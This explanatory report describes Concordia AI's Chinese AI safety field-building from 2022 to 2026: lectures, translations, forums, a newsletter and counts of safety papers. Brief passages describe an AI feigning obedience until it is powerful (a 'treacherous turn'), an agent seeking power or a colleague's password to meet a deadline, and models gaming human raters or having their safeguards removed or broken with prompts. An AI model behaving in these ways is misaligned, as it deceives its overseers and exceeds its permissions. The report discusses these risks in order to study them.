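# Concordia AI's Chinese-language AI safety courses and field-building, 2022 to 2025

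## What is Concordia AI, and what was missing from AI safety in China in 2022?

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. Brian Tse founded it and is its chief executive. From 2022 onwards, it tried to help build a community of AI safety researchers in China, mainly through lectures, courses, translations and expert forums. It also worked on policy advice and international dialogue.

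The organisation was earlier called Concordia Consulting (安远咨询). That name still appears in GovAI's *Brian Tse*, a profile page of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation with which Tse is affiliated. According to the profile, Tse wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter and advised several AI authors on publishing in China, so Tse's early work included moving AI texts between English and Chinese. Before that, Tse worked in investment banking at J.P. Morgan, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI.

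The fullest description of Concordia AI comes from its own staff, in *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024). They describe it as a certified social enterprise (a business with a social purpose) and the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. Its stated aim is AI that is "safe and aligned with global interests". They list three areas of work: advice on Chinese AI safety and governance, technical AI safety field-building in China, and international cooperation.

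They write that Concordia has no government or political funding or affiliation, and that it has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, which they disclose as a possible conflict of interest. Their description gives no budget, client names or headcount, so it is unclear how much of Concordia's income went into teaching or how many people did the teaching. Concordia has since opened a second office, in Singapore, according to the event listing *AI Governance in Singapore*. In July 2026 it launched a new version of a platform for monitoring the risks of advanced models, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

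### Terms

Field-building is work meant to increase the number and skill of people researching a subject, such as a lecture that persuades a doctoral student to change topic. It does not include the research the student then does. *AI Safety in China #1*, the first issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, describes this aim as supporting AI safety communities in China.

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022), which describes the research centre that the computer scientist Stuart Russell directs at Berkeley, uses social media feeds as an example. A company wants to show people things they value, but it can't measure that directly, so its engineers give the system a fixed objective that they can measure, such as engagement. The system then selects whatever keeps people engaged, and in Russell's view this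 has pushed users towards extremes. How much harm feeds have done is disputed, but either way the system does what its objective specifies, and that objective is a poor substitute for what people wanted.

Russell proposes that people stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine's task would instead be to help people get the future they prefer. It would start out uncertain about their preferences and treat human behaviour as evidence of them. Such a machine would have a reason to defer to people and let them switch it off, since it might be wrong about what they want.

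The stakes rise as AI systems become more capable, and much of the alignment literature is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Frontier AI safety, a slightly different category, is work on severe risks from the most capable general-purpose systems, such as misuse for weapons or loss of human control. Zhou, Ng and Tse also include narrow systems in dangerous domains, such as bioengineering models, but exclude autonomous weapons.

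The Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI "safety", protection against broadly harmful outcomes such as accidents and misuse, and AI "security", protection of the systems themselves against attack. A Chinese laboratory with the term in its name may work on either, so counting Chinese "AI safety" groups by name alone could give a number that is far too high.

### Chinese work on alignment around 2022

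Kwan Yee Ng, then a research analyst at Concordia, described the state of the field in a talk in February 2022 and later that year posted the text on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Ng had earlier been a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and had worked at Peking University, according to AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*, an Oxford profile page. The post was an answer to a question from a forum user, jskatt, in *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*

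Ng was an interested party. The same comment also describes Concordia's own work, including what Ng called the first lecture series on AI alignment in China, and ends with an offer to talk. Ng reported, roughly, that the field was thin and that influential people would welcome it, and an organisation that proposes to build a field benefits if readers believe both. But the parts of the account that can be checked against other sources mostly hold up.

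Ng's main evidence was an article on the risks of AGI, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). It appeared in a Chinese engineering journal, with funding from a consulting project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Ng presented it as the work of two scientists, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, "along with their colleagues". They are the last two of seven authors, but the last names on a scientific paper usually belong to the people who guided it. Huang was dean of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research laboratory, and Gao had briefed President Xi Jinping on AI in 2018. Ng wrote that both sat on a committee that advises on national AI policy.

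Liu and colleagues trace the danger to three problems. People cannot confirm an opaque system's actual goals. Algorithms and hardware fail in ways their designers did not foresee, as when a European rocket launch failed because a number was too large for the hardware to hold. And if a system can redesign itself, the people who built the first version could soon no longer understand it.

The part nearest to alignment concerns testing. The authors treat humans as principals and an AGI as their agent, like an employer and an employee, except that this employee can form strategies of its own from knowledge the employer lacks. Good behaviour in early tests is then weak evidence of good behaviour later. They take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom the idea of a "treacherous turn", in which a system obeys while it is weak and may stop once it has surpassed people. They conclude that people must choose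 the system's motives in advance, and they go through Bostrom's options:

- write the rules or goals in directly
- shape the system so that it limits its own ambitions
- begin with an agent whose motives are already good and make it more capable
- specify a procedure by which the system works out its own norms.

They also see why the direct route is hard. A system designed to keep people smiling could do so by making them happy or by stimulating their facial muscles.

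This is recognisably the alignment problem, described in 2021 by two of the best-connected AI scientists in China. But the article surveys other people's ideas and offers no experiment or new method for giving a machine goals. Its section on talent calls for more people, especially Chinese people, to work on AGI in general, including entrepreneurs, rather than for safety researchers. Huang also wanted AGI built. The article cites a 2018 exchange in which the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua advised against actively pursuing AGI, partly out of concern about its dangers, and Huang answered that humanity could not settle for narrow AI. The article is good evidence that senior scientists had read the English-language literature and took it seriously, but not that anyone was training students in it.

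The article agrees with Ng on that point. It says that Chinese universities and companies mostly concentrate on developing AI and pay little attention to the safety of AGI. This provides a source for the claim other than Concordia, although Concordia's Tse and Ng both contributed to an English translation of the article.

Ng's other example was the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*, Russell's book on alignment for general readers. Ng reported that in 2021 Huang and BAAI chairman Zhang Hongjiang endorsed it, and that Zhang discussed the book and AGI safety with Russell at a prominent Chinese AI conference. Russell confirms that a Chinese translation came out between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, but the evidence for the endorsements is Ng's account.

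An endorsement takes little effort to give and doesn't teach anybody how to do alignment work, but it is still useful. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that leading intellectuals help to frame policy in China, and a student who wanted to work on alignment could at least point to the head of a major laboratory who thought the subject respectable.

People outside BAAI also took up such questions. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang had written a long essay on the risks of superintelligence, and Ding devoted all of *ChinAI Newsletter #14* to translating it.

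### Robustness, interpretability and goals

Ng wrote that despite the high-profile support, "many Chinese AI safety researchers focus on areas like robustness and interpretability" rather than on topics closer to alignment, such as specifying goals.

Robustness is a system's resilience to external disturbance. A researcher might alter a few pixels of a photograph so that a classifier mistakes one object for another, then look for a training method that prevents the mistake. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, such as which internal features lead it to a given answer. Goal specification concerns what the system should try to do and how its designers can convey that to it.

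In the social media example, robustness work could make the feed resistant to fake accounts that try to game its rankings, and interpretability work could reveal that the model has learned to detect what makes a user angry. The feed would then be more reliable and better documented, but it would still maximise engagement. Someone would still have to find a better objective, or a way for the system to learn one.

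The division is less clean than Ng's sentence suggests. Liu and colleagues name opacity as a source of AGI risk because nobody can check the aims of a system they can't read, and on that view interpretability is part of the solution to alignment. Concordia itself later counted both robustness and interpretability as frontier AI safety when researchers applied them to the most capable models. Ng had identified something closer to a gap in safety research than a lack of it. China had people with the technical skills working on neighbouring problems, but few of them worked on the problem of AI systems' goals.

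It is hard to be more exact than "few," because Ng gave no count of papers or researchers and Concordia's own database of Chinese safety papers begins only in April 2023. The claim is plausible and comes from someone whose job was to follow the field, but there is no measured baseline for 2022 to compare later growth with.

### The missing course

Ng was replying to jskatt, who had asked whether there was any Mandarin equivalent of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an English-language introductory course on AI alignment and governance with weekly readings and group discussion. Nobody in the thread named one.

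Some reading on AI safety was already available in Chinese. One person replied with a list from the researcher Vael Gates, which included translations of *Human Compatible*, the *Alignment Newsletter* (a digest of new research), and two books partly about AI risk, *Life 3.0* and *The Precipice*. It also included the article by Liu and colleagues, which was originally written in Chinese. Other users named two Chinese organisations with AGI in their names. jskatt read the website of one, the Chinese Association for Artificial General Intelligence, through Google Translate and concluded that it was interested in making AI more capable. A newcomer could therefore find books and a newsletter, but no syllabus or discussion group.

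Another user pointed out that a translation plan had just won a prize in a competition for project ideas run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. jskatt was glad but thought it was the wrong plan, because it dealt only with the general ideas of effective altruism. jskatt objected that readers who wanted to do good would have to come to like effective altruism, then decide that alignment is important, then decide to work on it, before they asked where to begin. Some would drop out at each step; if one in three continued each time, to use an illustrative figure, about one in 27 would remain after three steps. Those readers would then find "very few (if any?) structured opportunities to skill up", in jskatt's words.

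Most of the route also seemed unnecessary. A machine learning student doesn't need a view on longtermism, the position that the far future matters greatly in ethics, or on health economists' measures for comparing charities. According to jskatt, the student needs to understand why AI might be extremely dangerous and why advanced capabilities might arrive soon. jskatt added, without explaining why, that translating alignment material might carry fewer risks than translating general effective altruism material. The reason may be political. Another user had warned that Chinese content must get past internet censorship, and a technical syllabus probably looks less like part of a foreign social movement than essays on how to live do.

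The argument about the route is convincing, but the one about language is weaker. jskatt reasoned that translation mattered because most Chinese people don't speak English, while admitting to having spent very little time on the subject. But the people who might do alignment research are a small group and not typical of the population. Machine learning research is published largely in English, and Liu and colleagues cite the English edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Many of the likeliest recruits could have read the English syllabus. They would more likely have lacked a reason to open it, people nearby to argue with, and someone to ask about what to work on next. A translated reading list provides none of these unless somebody also runs the course.

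## What did Concordia teach, translate and organise?

### The lecture series

Concordia's earliest known teaching was a series of lectures on AI alignment, which had recently finished when Ng wrote about it in 2022. In the reply to jskatt, Ng called it the first such series in China and named six speakers:

- Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who started the *Alignment Newsletter*
- Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the author of *Life 3.0*
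- David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge University
- Paul Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots
- Brian Christian, the author of *The Alignment Problem*, a book for general readers
- Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley.

The list of speakers is strong. Several had helped set the field's research agenda, and Shah's newsletter and Tegmark's book had already been translated into Mandarin, so listeners could read more afterwards. But Ng gave no dates, lecture titles or attendance figures, and didn't say whether the talks were in English or had interpreters. Ng is also the only source for the claim that the series was the first, though nobody in the thread named an earlier one.

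It is unknown whether Christiano lectured for Concordia on his best-known work, reinforcement learning from human feedback, but it illustrates what a lecture could offer a machine learning student. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the score that the first model is trained to maximise. This partly solves the problem of specifying goals, because nobody has to write down what a good answer is. But people can only reward what they can judge, so a model may learn to give answers that merely look right to them. A student who already knew reinforcement learning could follow this in an hour and leave with an open research problem.

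All six speakers worked in the United States or Britain. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a critical essay by a writer who had looked through Chinese AI safety forums online, complains that most posts there were in English and merely repeated or translated Western ideas. It would be harsh to extend that complaint to the lectures, because few people in China worked on alignment in 2022 and an organiser who wanted specialists had to look abroad. Relying on foreign specialists did create a practical difficulty, though, since a student in Beijing who liked Steinhardt's lecture could not easily join Steinhardt's group and would need a supervisor closer to home.

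### Translations

To advertise the lectures, Concordia's staff translated what Ng called "a bunch of AI alignment works" from English into Chinese. Ng didn't name the works. The translations may have outlasted the lectures, since articles stay online and can reach people who never heard of the series. Vael Gates's list includes Mandarin editions of *Human Compatible*, *The Precipice* and other works, but nobody in the thread credited Concordia with them.

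The translations that Concordia did identify later were mostly from Chinese into English. In 2023 Concordia AI announced a website, *Chinese Perspectives on AI*, with English translations of writing on AI risk by Chinese thinkers such as Zeng Yi, a senior researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It also led an English translation of a draft AI law by Chinese legal scholars for DigiChina, a Stanford project. These translations are more useful to English-language readers, such as policy analysts in Washington, than to students in China, who can read the originals.

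Tse also co-edited a Chinese book, 《全球视野下的人工智能治理》 (*Global Perspective on AI Governance*), published by Tongji University Press. The book is about governance, so it would not serve students as an introduction to technical alignment.

### Courses and universities

Concordia may also have run a Chinese-language course, a reading group or a fellowship, but no syllabus or list of participants has been found to confirm this.

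The evidence on university outreach is almost as thin. According to an undated Bush China Foundation profile, Tse has been invited to speak on global risks and foresight at Tsinghua and Peking University, two leading Chinese universities and good places to look for future researchers. Those talks could have dealt with AI at length or only in passing. Concordia also worked with several Tsinghua institutes on events and reports, which shows that it had contacts among senior staff there, but not that it taught their students.

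### The BAAI forum of June 2023

Public forums are much better documented. BAAI's annual conference in Beijing included a day-long forum on alignment and safety on June 10, 2023. Concordia AI was one of its hosts and also moderated it, and the speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Berkeley, Tsinghua, Peking University and BAAI. The forum's Chinese title was AI安全与对齐. The word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", but pairing it with 对齐 ("alignment") made clear that it meant safety.

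OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Chinese researchers to contribute to technical alignment research. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, explained why superintelligence might arrive sooner than Hinton had once expected and why people might struggle to control it. BAAI's Huang Tiejun, who had co-written the 2021 article on the risks of AGI, also discussed the difficulty of control, arguing that people know so little about how to build safe AI that the discussion can't be closed.

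Stuart Russell and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao discussed how an AI system's decisions could reflect everyone's interests. This is a harder version of the problem in Russell's book. A machine that serves two people may learn that one wants a road through the valley and the other wants the valley left alone, but observing them further won't settle whose preference should count for more. Economists and philosophers have long worked on such questions, so the problem also gives people who aren't machine learning specialists a way into AI safety.

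A doctoral student who hears Altman's appeal at a forum may decide to work on alignment, but after a day of speeches the student knows only that the problem exists and that famous people care about it, and is about as able to work on it as before. To do anything useful, the student has to read the earlier papers, reproduce an experiment or two, propose a change and have somebody explain why it won't work, which takes months. A course with weekly readings and a discussion group at least starts that process, and whoever runs it can see which students have understood the material.

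A forum can still matter a great deal because it gives a subject standing. Doctoral students usually need their supervisor's approval for a topic, and a supervisor who has seen Huang and Yao discuss alignment at a major Chinese conference is less likely to think it eccentric. A forum could therefore help students who never attended it. It could also bring applicants to any course on offer.

The number of students who attended is unknown. In its accounts of its forums, Concordia names the speakers and summarises their remarks but does not describe the audience. Because Concordia organised the forums itself, these accounts are better evidence of who spoke than of what attendees learned.

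### Hong Kong, December 2023

Six months later Concordia chaired a session on frontier AI safety at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, which Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) organised in Hong Kong. Concordia AI (2023) called the forum arguably China's most significant conference on AI governance. Thirteen guests spoke, seven of them from institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong. In the lecture series, by contrast, every speaker Ng named had worked abroad.

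The organisers asked what scientists and AI developers could do for frontier AI safety, and how governments could cooperate to get the benefits of frontier AI while reducing its risks.

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, opened the session. Zhang observed that large models show unexpected abilities but also make things up and lack robustness, and called for a "third generation" of AI based on new interpretable and robust methods. This was close to the research that Ng had described as typical of Chinese AI safety in 2022. Zhou Bowen, then a professor at Tsinghua, spoke more directly about alignment, stressing how hard it is to align AI with human values. Zhou predicted that aligning a model would eventually take more computing power than training it, and wanted spending on alignment to rise accordingly.

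The developers' answers were more about procedure. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic presented the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter security precautions as a model's abilities become more dangerous. Such a policy only works if the company can measure those abilities. The panel agreed that evaluations were important and that the existing ones had limits. Xie Xing of Microsoft Research Asia wanted researchers from several disciplines to build more reliable ones.

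Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University raised the question of whether developers should release frontier models openly, and the speakers had no simple rule to offer. Open release lets outside researchers study a model, but it also lets anybody remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the model back. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that some frontier models might be unsuitable for open release, but that keeping models closed does not guarantee safety. Some panellists believed that frontier AI favoured attackers over defenders and that developers would need several layers of protection.

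The second half was about policy. Gao Qiqi, a political scientist in Shanghai, argued that technical alignment can't replace governance by many parties, including outside auditors. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, thought that geopolitical tension was leading countries to regulate too little.

A student could have taken several research topics from the first half. Evaluation was the most approachable because it needs less computing power than training a large model. But nobody offered a programme for pursuing any of these topics. The panellists seem to have noticed this, because their closing proposals included programmes to encourage interdisciplinary research on AI safety.

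At the end of the session, Concordia released a draft report in Chinese on best practices for frontier AI safety, written with two Tsinghua institutes and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large research institute. The report was for developers and policymakers, and Concordia hoped other institutions would use it to make their own models safer.

### Shanghai, July 2024

Concordia's next large forum was on July 5, 2024, at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference (WAIC). A deputy secretary-general of the city government opened it and spoke of Shanghai's support for researchers in AI safety and governance, which gave the forum a standing that a lecture series could not provide. The day's sessions covered safety research, safety testing, policy guidance, and international governance (Concordia AI, 2024).

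The research session came closest to addressing the alignment problem. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, summarised an international scientific report on AI safety and stressed how far technical methods fell short. Gao Wen, Huang's co-author on the 2021 article, sorted the risks of AGI into technical flaws, dangers from greater capability, and ethical problems from use and misuse. Gao wanted models that people can interpret and whose values they can control.

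Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned that existing alignment methods are fragile and that people can often break them deliberately, for instance with a carefully worded prompt. One tool she recommended is activation steering. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can run the model on, for example, honest and dishonest statements and record the average difference in activations. They can then add that difference to the activations while the model answers a new question, which may push it towards honesty without retraining. The method uses interpretability to control behaviour, so it could suit the many Chinese researchers who already had interpretability skills.

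Song then joined three researchers from Chinese institutions for a discussion: Shao Jing, who led a team on large model safety at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Yang Yaodong of Peking University, and Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Duan Yawen, who managed Concordia's technical programmes, moderated. They agreed that existing alignment techniques could not ensure that models are safe, and each brought up a different problem:

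- Yang was worried about systems that copy or improve themselves without human involvement.
- Song wanted to detect early on when an agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) derives a dangerous subgoal from the goal it was given.
- Zhang wanted to detect harmful behaviour from inside the model while an agent acts in an open environment.
- Shao expected risks to grow in specialised fields such as the sciences.

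The problem Song raised is that an AI agent may seek power without being asked to, because power is useful for almost any goal. For example, if a company tells an agent to finish a set of simulations by Friday, an agent that plans well may work out that more computing power would help, and so would the password to a colleague's account. Ng had found such questions, about what systems end up trying to do, neglected in China in 2022. Song was speaking with three researchers from Chinese institutions, two of whom worked at universities and could in principle supervise students. Their discussion is the best-documented case of a Concordia event that dealt with alignment research in detail.

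In the session on testing, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended that evaluators measure marginal risk, for example how much more a model helps someone make a poison than a web search would. He also warned that results can depend on a prompt's wording, so a model may look safe only because the tester asked in the wrong way. Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory believed that people still understood little about the risks of large models and called for more rigorous methods. Wei Kai, from a government-affiliated research academy, argued that independent testers provide a public good and can lower companies' safety costs.

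Several speakers proposed numerical targets for safety work. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, proposed devoting 10% of AI research and development to safety, and the legal scholar Ji Weidong supported one-third. Zhou Bowen, by then the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a "45-degree law", by which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a line that climbs at 45 degrees on a graph. This law is hard to apply because nobody has a common unit for measuring gains in safety and capability. If a large institution carried out any of these proposals, it would increase the number of safety researchers more than another forum could.

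The rest of the day was about policy and diplomacy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggested that Chinese and American experts compare safety practices before seeking a formal agreement. Ng, by then a senior manager at Concordia, moderated that discussion. Research was one of four themes, so a smaller share of the day would have been relevant to a student interested in alignment than at the BAAI forum.

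Concordia put the recordings on YouTube, which the Chinese authorities block on the mainland. Unless it also posted them on a Chinese site, mainland viewers had to get around the block to watch them.

### Shanghai, July 2025

Concordia hosted another AI Safety and Governance Forum at WAIC in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a recap of the whole conference, mentions the forum only briefly and leaves the speakers and questions for a later post. Concordia also published a short Chinese summary on WeChat, which people in mainland China could open.

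The recap is more useful on the wider conference, where Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025, up from 15 in 2024, among more than a hundred smaller forums. For the first time, one of the conference's flagship sessions was explicitly about safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions launched that February, organised it. In the main forum, Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that AI systems that direct their own training could develop beyond human control.

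By 2025, a researcher at WAIC could hear about severe AI risks from several organisers, some with far more official backing than Concordia. If forums mainly serve to make a subject respectable, each additional one probably achieves less once government advisers are raising the subject on the main stage. Training in AI safety would have been harder to find elsewhere.

Concordia had also begun to help with technical work. At the same conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a framework it had written with Concordia for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. The framework sets red lines that a model must not cross, and early warning signs that come before them, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception. Concordia's technical staff also contributed to an accompanying report, in which researchers tested whether 18 models had reached the warning signs or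 red lines. A student could try to design a better test for one of those warning signs, which is a more definite starting point than anything on record from the speeches.

Some of Concordia's other events were too small or too private to recruit newcomers, and the participants were already specialists. In December 2024, Concordia AI and the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing, held a closed-door discussion of safety testing in Singapore with just over 20 researchers and professionals. At WAIC in 2025, Concordia co-hosted a closed-door workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. Participants at both could repeat what they had heard but not reveal who had said it, a rule that helps officials and company staff speak freely.

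### The newsletter

Concordia started *AI Safety in China*, an English-language newsletter, in 2023. In the first issue, it described, among other things, a Peking University laboratory's "safe RLHF", a version of the feedback method that Christiano helped to develop, with added constraints meant to keep the model from giving harmful answers. Concordia's staff reported that the resulting model did better on safety measures than a comparable one, but said they could not yet tell how promising the approach was. Readers abroad who know no Chinese could learn from this summary that the laboratory exists and roughly what it does. A researcher in China could read the original paper, and would need more detail than the newsletter gives to build on the work.

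Concordia AI planned to publish an issue of *AI Safety in China* every two weeks, but the issue covering January to March 2025 was only number 19, about half of what that schedule would have produced. In that issue, Concordia AI attributed its delay to the AI summit in France and other research projects, and promised to return to monthly publication (*AI Safety in China #19*, 2025).

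## Did a research community grow, and how much did Concordia contribute?

The best available measure of growth is Concordia's own count of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. Concordia maintains a database of these papers and publishes the totals in its newsletter and in *The State of AI Safety in China*, a report series that began in October 2023.

### How Concordia counts papers

According to the spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, a paper qualifies if Chinese authors contributed substantially to it and it studies frontier models, including those built for scientific research. Preprints, which authors post online before peer review, also count. The staff sort the papers into four categories adapted from the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks: alignment, robustness, monitoring (interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities) and systemic safety, which covers wider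 problems such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes.

To identify research groups, the staff look at the last two or three authors listed on each paper, who are likely the supervisors. They call a group "key" if at least one member is among these last authors on three or more papers.

Including only papers on frontier models keeps the database manageable but makes its growth harder to interpret. A researcher who protected image classifiers against altered pixels in 2023 and switched to protecting chatbots in 2024 would have only the later papers counted. China already had many robustness researchers in 2022, so some of the rise probably comes from people who switched to frontier models rather than from newcomers to safety. Interpretability also looks scarce in the database partly because much of that research uses smaller models, which are excluded.

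Concordia promotes the field it is measuring, so it has an interest in a rising count, but its reports do include unflattering figures. The number of key groups fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024, after the staff raised the standard to three papers in the past year. They removed five groups, merged two at Tsinghua and added four. The greater risk is that Concordia's staff have to judge whether each paper is relevant to frontier safety, and no outside group seems to have repeated the count.

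### The trend

| Period | Papers per month | Key groups at the latest count |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | 13 (lower standard) |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 | 11 |
| 2024, to mid-December | 18 | 24 |
| June 2025 | about 36 | no figure |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The figures for June 2025 and April 2026 come from Concordia's July 2026 report, as cited in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The number of papers rose by 21 between those dates, or about 58% (21/36).

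Two single months don't establish a trend. Researchers rush to meet the same conference deadlines and often post their preprints at about the same time, so monthly totals swing widely. If papers appeared independently and the true average had stayed at about 46 a month, monthly totals would typically stray from it by about seven, the square root of 46, and two months would differ by 21 or more only about 3% of the time. Because papers cluster around deadlines, the real chance of such a difference is higher. Someone who compared two other months could find a much larger rise, or none.

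The comparison with 2024 is more convincing. June 2025 had twice as many papers as the average month in 2024, and April 2026 had more than three times as many. Increases that large can't plausibly be due to chance, though Concordia could have loosened its criteria. In its review of 2024, Concordia suggested that interest might be levelling off, because output held steady through the year. Output evidently rose again, but without figures for the other months of 2025, it's unclear when or how smoothly.

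The group counts are harder to interpret. Concordia reported that key groups more than doubled between May and December 2024, and thought that more researchers might be making safety their main focus. But the database had also grown from about 13 months of papers to about 20. A professor who steadily guides two papers a year would miss the threshold of three papers in 13 months but reach it in 20. If the staff counted papers from the whole database, some of the groups they added were already doing this work. Between December 2024 and the 2026 report, the number of groups rose by just four while monthly output tripled. Existing groups may have become more productive, or Concordia may have raised its standard again.

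More papers also don't necessarily mean safer products. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 models, only nine of which had results by launch day. The companies may have tested other models privately, and the total includes models from years when fewer people expected such disclosure. Still, publishing safety test results has not become normal practice among Chinese developers, even as research has grown.

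### Links between Concordia's programmes and later research

Research on frontier safety clearly grew, but it is hard to find anyone who took it up because of Concordia. There seems to be no public list of people who attended its lectures, no follow-up survey, and no paper, job or research group that anyone credits to one of its programmes. Such evidence may exist privately. If Concordia kept its registration lists, it could compare them with the authors in its own database.

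In the best-documented cases, the research came before the event. Yang Yaodong of Peking University spoke at Concordia's Shanghai forum in July 2024, but the report Concordia published that May had already described Yang's alignment papers, including work on using a weaker model to correct a stronger one. The report also listed groups at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where two of the other panellists worked. Concordia presumably invited these people because they were working on safety. The forum may have influenced their later work, but it can't explain how they started.

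Many leaders of the early groups were also experienced researchers. In eight of the 11 groups on the spring 2024 list, at least one guiding author had received a best-paper award or nomination at a major conference, or ranked in the top 2% of their field by a citation-based measure. Concordia offers this as a sign that their safety work will be good. It also suggests that the field grew at first because established scientists turned to safety and brought their students and equipment with them. A forum, or a conversation after one, could have influenced that shift more than an introductory course, which probably had little effect on it.

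Concordia's clearest contribution to research is its work with the Shanghai AI Laboratory on the 2025 risk framework and the tests that accompanied it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes these tests as a change from China's earlier, limited engagement with risks such as strategic deception. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought the tests brought the laboratory closer to British and American evaluators in the risks it studied and the methods it used. The laboratory used evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

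This matters because the Shanghai AI Laboratory produces a lot of safety research. It co-authored roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's latest count, according to EconoTimes. But the laboratory had released SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions on subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, more than a year before the framework, so the framework didn't introduce it to safety. The framework was also mainly research and policy work rather than field-building, although junior staff who worked on the tests may have learned a good deal from them.

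### Other causes of growth

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about five months before the first papers in Concordia's database. Concordia itself dates the sharp rise in interest to the two years after that release. Chatbots gave robustness researchers a new kind of system to attack and defend, and Chinese companies a commercial reason to control their models' output. From 2023 the government required developers of public chatbots to register them and assess their safety, and developers registered 238 systems in 2024. These assessments mostly concern political content, discrimination and commercial violations, so they don't lead directly to alignment research, but they probably created paid work for people who can test models.

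Some scientists took up the subject without such a prompt. Zhou Zhihua and Huang Tiejun had their exchange over AGI in 2018, four years before Ng described Concordia's lectures.

The state became more involved in 2024. That July, a major Communist Party meeting called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The Shanghai and Beijing city governments each set up a safety and governance laboratory, though Concordia AI found no later news of the Shanghai laboratory's work. By the end of the year, at least three government-backed institutions had published tests for frontier risks. Some of this research came from institutions with other priorities. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an overview of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of foreign AI safety institutes, notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory exists mainly to advance AI and support the country's AI industry. Such a laboratory can offer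 researchers salaries and computing power, which matter more to most careers than inspiring talks do.

International meetings gave Chinese scientists another route into AI safety. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for continued research on frontier safety. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers five times since October 2023, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Another organisation, the Safe AI Forum, convenes the dialogues. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines for AI that included copying itself without human involvement, seeking power and deceiving people.

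Concordia had some part in this diplomacy. Tse attended the British summit and gave other participants the first *State of AI Safety in China* report. That may have helped foreign officials take Chinese research seriously, but any effect on the number of researchers in China would have been very indirect.

CnAISDA launched at the AI summit in France in February 2025, too late to explain the growth of 2023 and 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Its leaders include the former diplomat Fu Ying, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the government adviser Xue Lan. CnAISDA gives safety research more official standing than Concordia could, but AI Frontiers describes its resources as limited. How much it has contributed since its launch is unknown.

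All these causes overlap with Concordia's events, so national totals can't separate their effects. A comparison between universities might, but nobody appears to have made one. If departments where Concordia had been active later produced more safety papers than similar departments elsewhere, that would be some evidence of influence, especially if both groups had started at the same level.

### Talks or paid jobs?

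The sharpest criticism of early field-building in China is *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, which a writer using the name Lao Mein posted in late April 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum that has long covered AI risk. Lao Mein complained that the Chinese forums repeated Western ideas and said that most of their members were expatriates or people outside China. Lao Mein also considered Concordia the only significant safety organisation and said it did only field-building. Lao Mein wrote "I see no field" despite more than five years of such work by Chinese effective altruists.

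Lao Mein proposed hiring people into well-paid technical jobs. Colleagues who heard about AI risk generally found it interesting and said they would consider changing jobs if a company working on it paid well, but then they went back to their usual work. Lao Mein thought these jobs would give the subject prestige, and that without them it would look like play-acting: "You don't go around making speeches, you hire people." Lao Mein also thought ten graduates doing technical alignment in Shanghai would do more to build a field than ten expatriates organising events in Beijing.

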